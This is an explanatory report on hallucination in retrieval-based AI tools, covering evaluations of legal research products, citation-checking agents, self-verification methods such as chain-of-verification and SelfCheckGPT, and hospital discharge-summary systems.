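Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found similar failures in commercial legal research tools. They asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, and it described a real case decided by someone else. The search had probably matched the word "judge" and a plaintiff called William Luther. In another answer, Lexis+ AI gave a legal test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a case that was still valid but relied on the abandoned test. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research misread its sources and reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court had decided on a point about fraudulent loans in *Robers v. U.S.*

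Missed passages are harder to notice because nothing in the answer points to them. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) traced many of the provisions missed by a research tool called STARA to a filter that kept only those with certain wording. States phrase the same rule in different ways, so the filter discarded some relevant laws before the model could read them.

The way a system attaches citations can also hide errors. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's tool wrote its statements first, then added citations but left out those to overruled cases. Statements from those cases stayed in the answer without a citation, which made it hardest to check the claims that were most likely to be false.

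### From factuality to faithfulness

A model given a good passage only has to report what the passage contains, rather than recall facts from its training. Retrieval therefore turns part of the factuality problem into a faithfulness problem. This is usually an improvement, because a reader or a program can compare the answer with the passage. But someone still has to check that the passage is true, current and relevant.

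Suppose the search supplies a correct passage for 90 of 100 questions, and the model reports what it reads accurately 95% of the time. It will answer about 86 questions correctly, misread the passage for about five, and accurately report an incorrect passage for the other nine or ten. Source-aware decoding and training for faithfulness can reduce only the misreadings. A program that compares each answer with its passage will miss the other nine or ten errors, because those answers match their passages.

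Magesh and colleagues graded the correctness and groundedness of answers separately. A correct answer is grounded if it cites a legal authority that supports it, ungrounded if it cites nothing, and misgrounded if it cites something that doesn't support it. For example, "The Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage" is correct, but it is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

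LexisNexis used a narrower standard when it advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. The claim is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. A tool could meet that standard by citing the same famous case in every answer, even when the case was irrelevant to the question.

A misgrounded citation takes longer to catch than an invented one, because a reader who looks up the case will find it. In an interview for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), one public defender said that legal AI tools often wrote reasonable-sounding text and cited cases that did not support it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a checker must also ask whether the authority applies in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. The clinic's 2019 page does give the number 12, but it would fail the date check.

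### Tests of legal research tools

Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked three commercial tools that use retrieval 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance, so they couldn't pick ones that made the tools look bad. People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had only the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with 85% of the original grades.

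| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | About 17% | 175 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents, so retrieval probably helped. But incomplete answers, which include refusals and correct answers without citations, make Ask Practical Law AI look safer than it was. Almost half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, about the same as for Westlaw, compared with a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by its owner's in-house lawyers, so it often lacked the material to answer.

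Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more chances to contain an error. If Lexis+ AI had written answers of that length and kept its own rate of errors per word, its hallucination rate would have been about 26%. Length therefore explains roughly half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

These figures are out of date, since LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test. Afane and colleagues tested later products from both companies on a different task, answering 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws. The answer key came from a survey that attorneys at the US Department of Labor had compiled by hand.

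| Tool | Accuracy | True "yes" cases found | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% | 76% |

Westlaw's tool often answered "yes" when it found a law on a related topic, while Lexis+ AI missed most of the relevant laws. Westlaw's tool accepted only 300 characters, so the researchers couldn't give it the full context for each question. Lexis+ AI didn't have this problem, but its answers depended on how much it had to search. When the researchers asked 24 questions about three states at a time instead of all fifty, half of its answers changed and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%.

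STARA has an advantage in this comparison, because some of the researchers had helped to develop it. The researchers also report a corrected accuracy of 92% for STARA, after finding that 135 of its 181 apparent false "yes" answers referred to real laws that the government attorneys had missed. They didn't fully correct the other tools' scores. A full correction could lower the score of Lexis+ AI, since some of its "no" answers may have counted as right only because the attorneys had missed the same laws. STARA's uncorrected 83% is therefore the fairer figure to compare with 58% and 64%.

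STARA's design probably explains much of its lead. It processes each provision together with the definitions and cross-references that affect its meaning. This is slow, taking about 50 minutes to answer one question for all fifty states, whereas vendors of the commercial products promise a survey in minutes. The government attorneys took six months to compile their full survey.

### Assistants that search the web

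Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared ChatGPT, which searched the open web, with three specialised legal tools and a group of lawyers working without generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions about US law. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who or what had written it.

When the AI products gave an answer, ChatGPT, which searched the open web, scored 80% for accuracy, and the legal tools, which searched specialised databases, scored between 78% and 81%. The legal tools scored an average of six points higher for citing relevant and valid sources.

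On an overall score that also counted sources and presentation, the AI products got 74% to 78% and the lawyers got 69%. The lawyers wrote shorter answers, which lost marks for leaving out expected points, so their lower score doesn't mean they made more false statements. For the same reason, an accuracy score of 80% doesn't imply a hallucination rate of 20%.

ChatGPT couldn't find the right documents for eight questions. In some of those cases it reported this and then answered from memory, which made the problem one of factuality again rather than faithfulness.

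The test may overstate how well the products perform. Companies had to agree to take part and could withdraw before publication. Those that had signed up for an earlier version chose not to be included. Each question also included the jurisdiction to search, which made retrieval easier.

A medical comparison gives less reason for confidence in web search. *Comparative quality, readability, and factual reliability of four publicly accessible chatbot systems* covers 432 answers to questions about heart failure, which reviewers checked against a clinical guideline and other evidence. They found hallucinations in 5.6% of DeepSeek's answers, 7.4% of ChatGPT's, 9.3% of Copilot's and 14.8% of Perplexity's. Perplexity had the highest rate even though it is the service most closely built around web search. But the four services also use different models, so the comparison can't show whether searching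 caused the difference.

### Checking a draft claim by claim

Developers can use the evaluators' claim-by-claim procedure to check a draft before the user sees it, and have a model remove or correct the claims that fail.

Chain-of-verification, a method from 2023, does this without a search engine. The model writes a draft, then a list of questions that would test its claims. It answers each question separately, ideally without seeing the draft, and then uses the answers to revise the draft. If the model writes that the clinic opened with 20 beds, one question might be "How many beds did the clinic open with?" Hiding the draft helps because a model that has just read "20 beds" is more likely to repeat it.

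When there is a source, the program can check the draft against it instead of against the model's memory. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) describes a loop for summarizing hospital stays. A detector marks the statements that the patient's record doesn't support, the model revises them and keeps the rest, and the detector checks the new version. The loop ends when the detector finds no more errors or after a fixed number of rounds.

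The program needs to check the draft again after a correction, because correcting one statement can make another false. Suppose the draft says that the clinic "opened with 20 beds, more than any other clinic in the district". Changing 20 to 12 fixes the number but may leave a false comparison. A model can also make a correct claim false while rewriting the one beside it. The program can compare the revised text with the original draft to find which claims changed, then recheck those and any that depend on them.

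### When wrong answers agree

SelfCheckGPT, also from 2023, checks an answer without using a source or a search. It samples several other answers to the same prompt and tests whether they support each sentence in the first one. A model that is making up an obscure person's birthday will usually give a different date each time, so disagreement between the answers is a sign that the date is invented.

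Comparing several of a model's answers won't catch an error it makes consistently. If a model wrongly says "20 beds" 95% of the time, five answers will all contain that number 77% of the time. Such errors can be common. When Kalai and colleagues had models answer twice, the check missed about a third of the wrong answers from three of the models and two-thirds of those from Claude Opus 4.5.

Agreement checks can also raise false alarms on long texts. Two good summaries of the same article may include different details, so a detail can be correct even if it appears in only one of them.

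Checking a draft with a separate model helps only if that model makes different mistakes from the writer. Suppose the writer gets 10% of its claims wrong and the checker misses a tenth of those errors. Only 1% of the claims are then both wrong and undetected. But if half of the writer's errors come from falsehoods the checker also learned, and the checker approves all of those, the figure rises to 5.5%. Models from different companies can learn the same falsehoods because they train on many of the same web pages. Giving the checker a search engine reduces this risk, unless it finds the same outdated page as the writer.

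Plausible errors are hard to detect, even for a dedicated checker. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes an agent that rates medical answers for risk of hallucination. In a test with 200 questions, each with a true and a false answer, the agent would rate a randomly chosen false answer as riskier than a randomly chosen true one about 77% of the time. It reliably caught explicit inventions, such as a made-up biological mechanism, but was less sensitive to false statements that fitted their context.

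### Search agents that check citations

Courts increasingly need reliable checkers. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a public tracker of AI hallucinations in court had reached 2,203 entries, and more than half of these (1,264) dated from 2026. Each case takes time to handle, though part of the increase may come from wider use of AI and more attention to the problem.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested whether AI agents could check legal citations. They took excerpts from American appeal briefs filed before 2022, to avoid text written by AI, and inserted errors into half of them. The errors included nonexistent cases, wrong case names, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and false accounts of what the court decided. They also added model-written descriptions of court decisions, which brought the total to 1,300 examples, and used 390 for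 the test.

The main agent kept a record that marked each citation, quotation and legal claim as correct, hallucinated or pending. At each step it chose an action, such as searching a legal database or reading a court opinion, and updated the record. It had up to 30 steps per excerpt. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which organised the work in its own way.

| Checker | Errors found | Flags that were real errors |
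|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-5 as a search agent | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a search agent | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |

Searching helped GPT-5 find many more errors, but about six in ten of its flags were still false alarms. Claude Code's flags were much more reliable, though it missed over a third of the errors. GPT-5 might suit a law clerk who can check every flag, but a busy lawyer might stop reading its warnings.

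Both would raise a higher share of false alarms in ordinary use, because errors would be rarer than in the test data, where about a quarter of the citations contained one. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write legal documents, 6.6% of its citations were to cases that didn't exist or gave the wrong case name. If errors were that rare and Claude Code flagged sound citations as often as in the test, only about 40% of its flags would mark real errors.

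Detection also varied by type of error. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. Many page numbers appear only in commercial databases that the agents couldn't use. Missing records also caused false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that the free database CourtListener didn't recognise. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5, which more often looked for the case elsewhere.

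Checking agents can already be useful despite these problems. They found more than ten uncorrected citation mistakes in the original human-written briefs.

### What revision does to style, length and cost

Removing an unsupported detail rarely harms a sentence, and *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* reports that its loop maintains overall fluency. Larger repairs may read less smoothly, because a model that can change only the marked passages can do little to smooth the text around them. If the model rewrites everything, the prose may improve, but the program then has more claims to recheck.

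Different repairs affect a summary's length differently. Deleting "opposite the railway station" shortens it, while changing 20 to 12 leaves its length the same. Adding a qualification or citation lengthens it.

The amount of computing required is easier to measure. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half of the excerpts contained no more than two citations. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of all excerpts, and running out of steps caused more than a third of its missed errors. It often wasted steps repeating a search that had already failed.

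The excerpts averaged about 3.5 citations, so GPT-5 needed roughly 4.4 steps per citation. The longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000 citations, which would take about 4,400 steps at that rate. Checking is also becoming harder, because across eight generations of ChatGPT models from 2023 to 2025, newer models generally put more citations in each document and referred to less famous cases.

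People without lawyers are often least able to pay for these checks. Commercial legal databases charge for access, and the free American ones have gaps. Canada has a free public database with nearly complete coverage of cases since 2001, so checking whether a Canadian case exists may take only one search.

### Patient records

Hospitals already have the source for a patient summary, but a patient's record can contain hundreds of notes. In a preprint from August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated a tool from the records company Epic across seven hospitals. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the tool wrote 706 summaries and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes repeat a great deal, so this percentage doesn't show how much important information the tool missed, though Yesil Science calls the tool's selection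 cherry-picking.

The researchers built a detector that split summaries into small factual units and checked each one. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units in 671 summaries. The headline's "twelve percent of time" is misleading because far more than 12% of the summaries probably contained a flagged unit. A typical summary contained about 60 units, of which the detector flagged about seven.

The detector's accuracy is less certain, because its 96.95% agreement with doctors was measured on a validation set of only 295 units from five summaries. If it disagreed with doctors equally often elsewhere, the true rate could be between about 9% and 15%, depending on whether the disagreements were false alarms or missed errors. When the tool wrote a summary twice, the two versions had the same meaning only 37.9% of the time. An agreement check would flag many of these differences without showing which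 version was wrong.

Stanford (2026) ran a ten-week pilot, starting in August 2025, of a system that emailed draft discharge summaries every morning to 11 doctors on a 24-bed unit. The system cross-checked its drafts and added citations. According to epocrates, the doctors used AI-written text in 57% of 384 discharges and never reported a citation error. They gave detailed safety feedback on 100 summaries, and TechTarget reports that they noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. They rated 88% as having no potential for harm.

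The 2% and the 11.79% aren't comparable. Stanford's figure is a share of summaries, and it includes only the problems that busy doctors noticed and reported. Stanford also counted inaccuracies separately from hallucinations. Under Ji and colleagues' definition, a wrong dose that contradicts the record would count as a hallucination, so the share of affected summaries could be as high as 22%.

Doctors may also miss errors because the drafts read well. At NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, researchers tested an Epic tool on 100 admissions. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of the doctor-written ones. Senior doctors who reviewed the summaries then found more inaccuracies in the AI-written ones, so at least some of the lighter editing left errors uncorrected.

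Hospitals can't rely indefinitely on users to report such errors. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a retrieval-based assistant at a European university hospital. After a pilot with 28 doctors, the hospital made it available to everyone, and 1,028 people used it over five months. They sent less feedback than the pilot group had, which Yuksel attributes to routine use. Reported errors could therefore fall just because people had stopped reporting them, so Yuksel recommends adding automatic monitoring.
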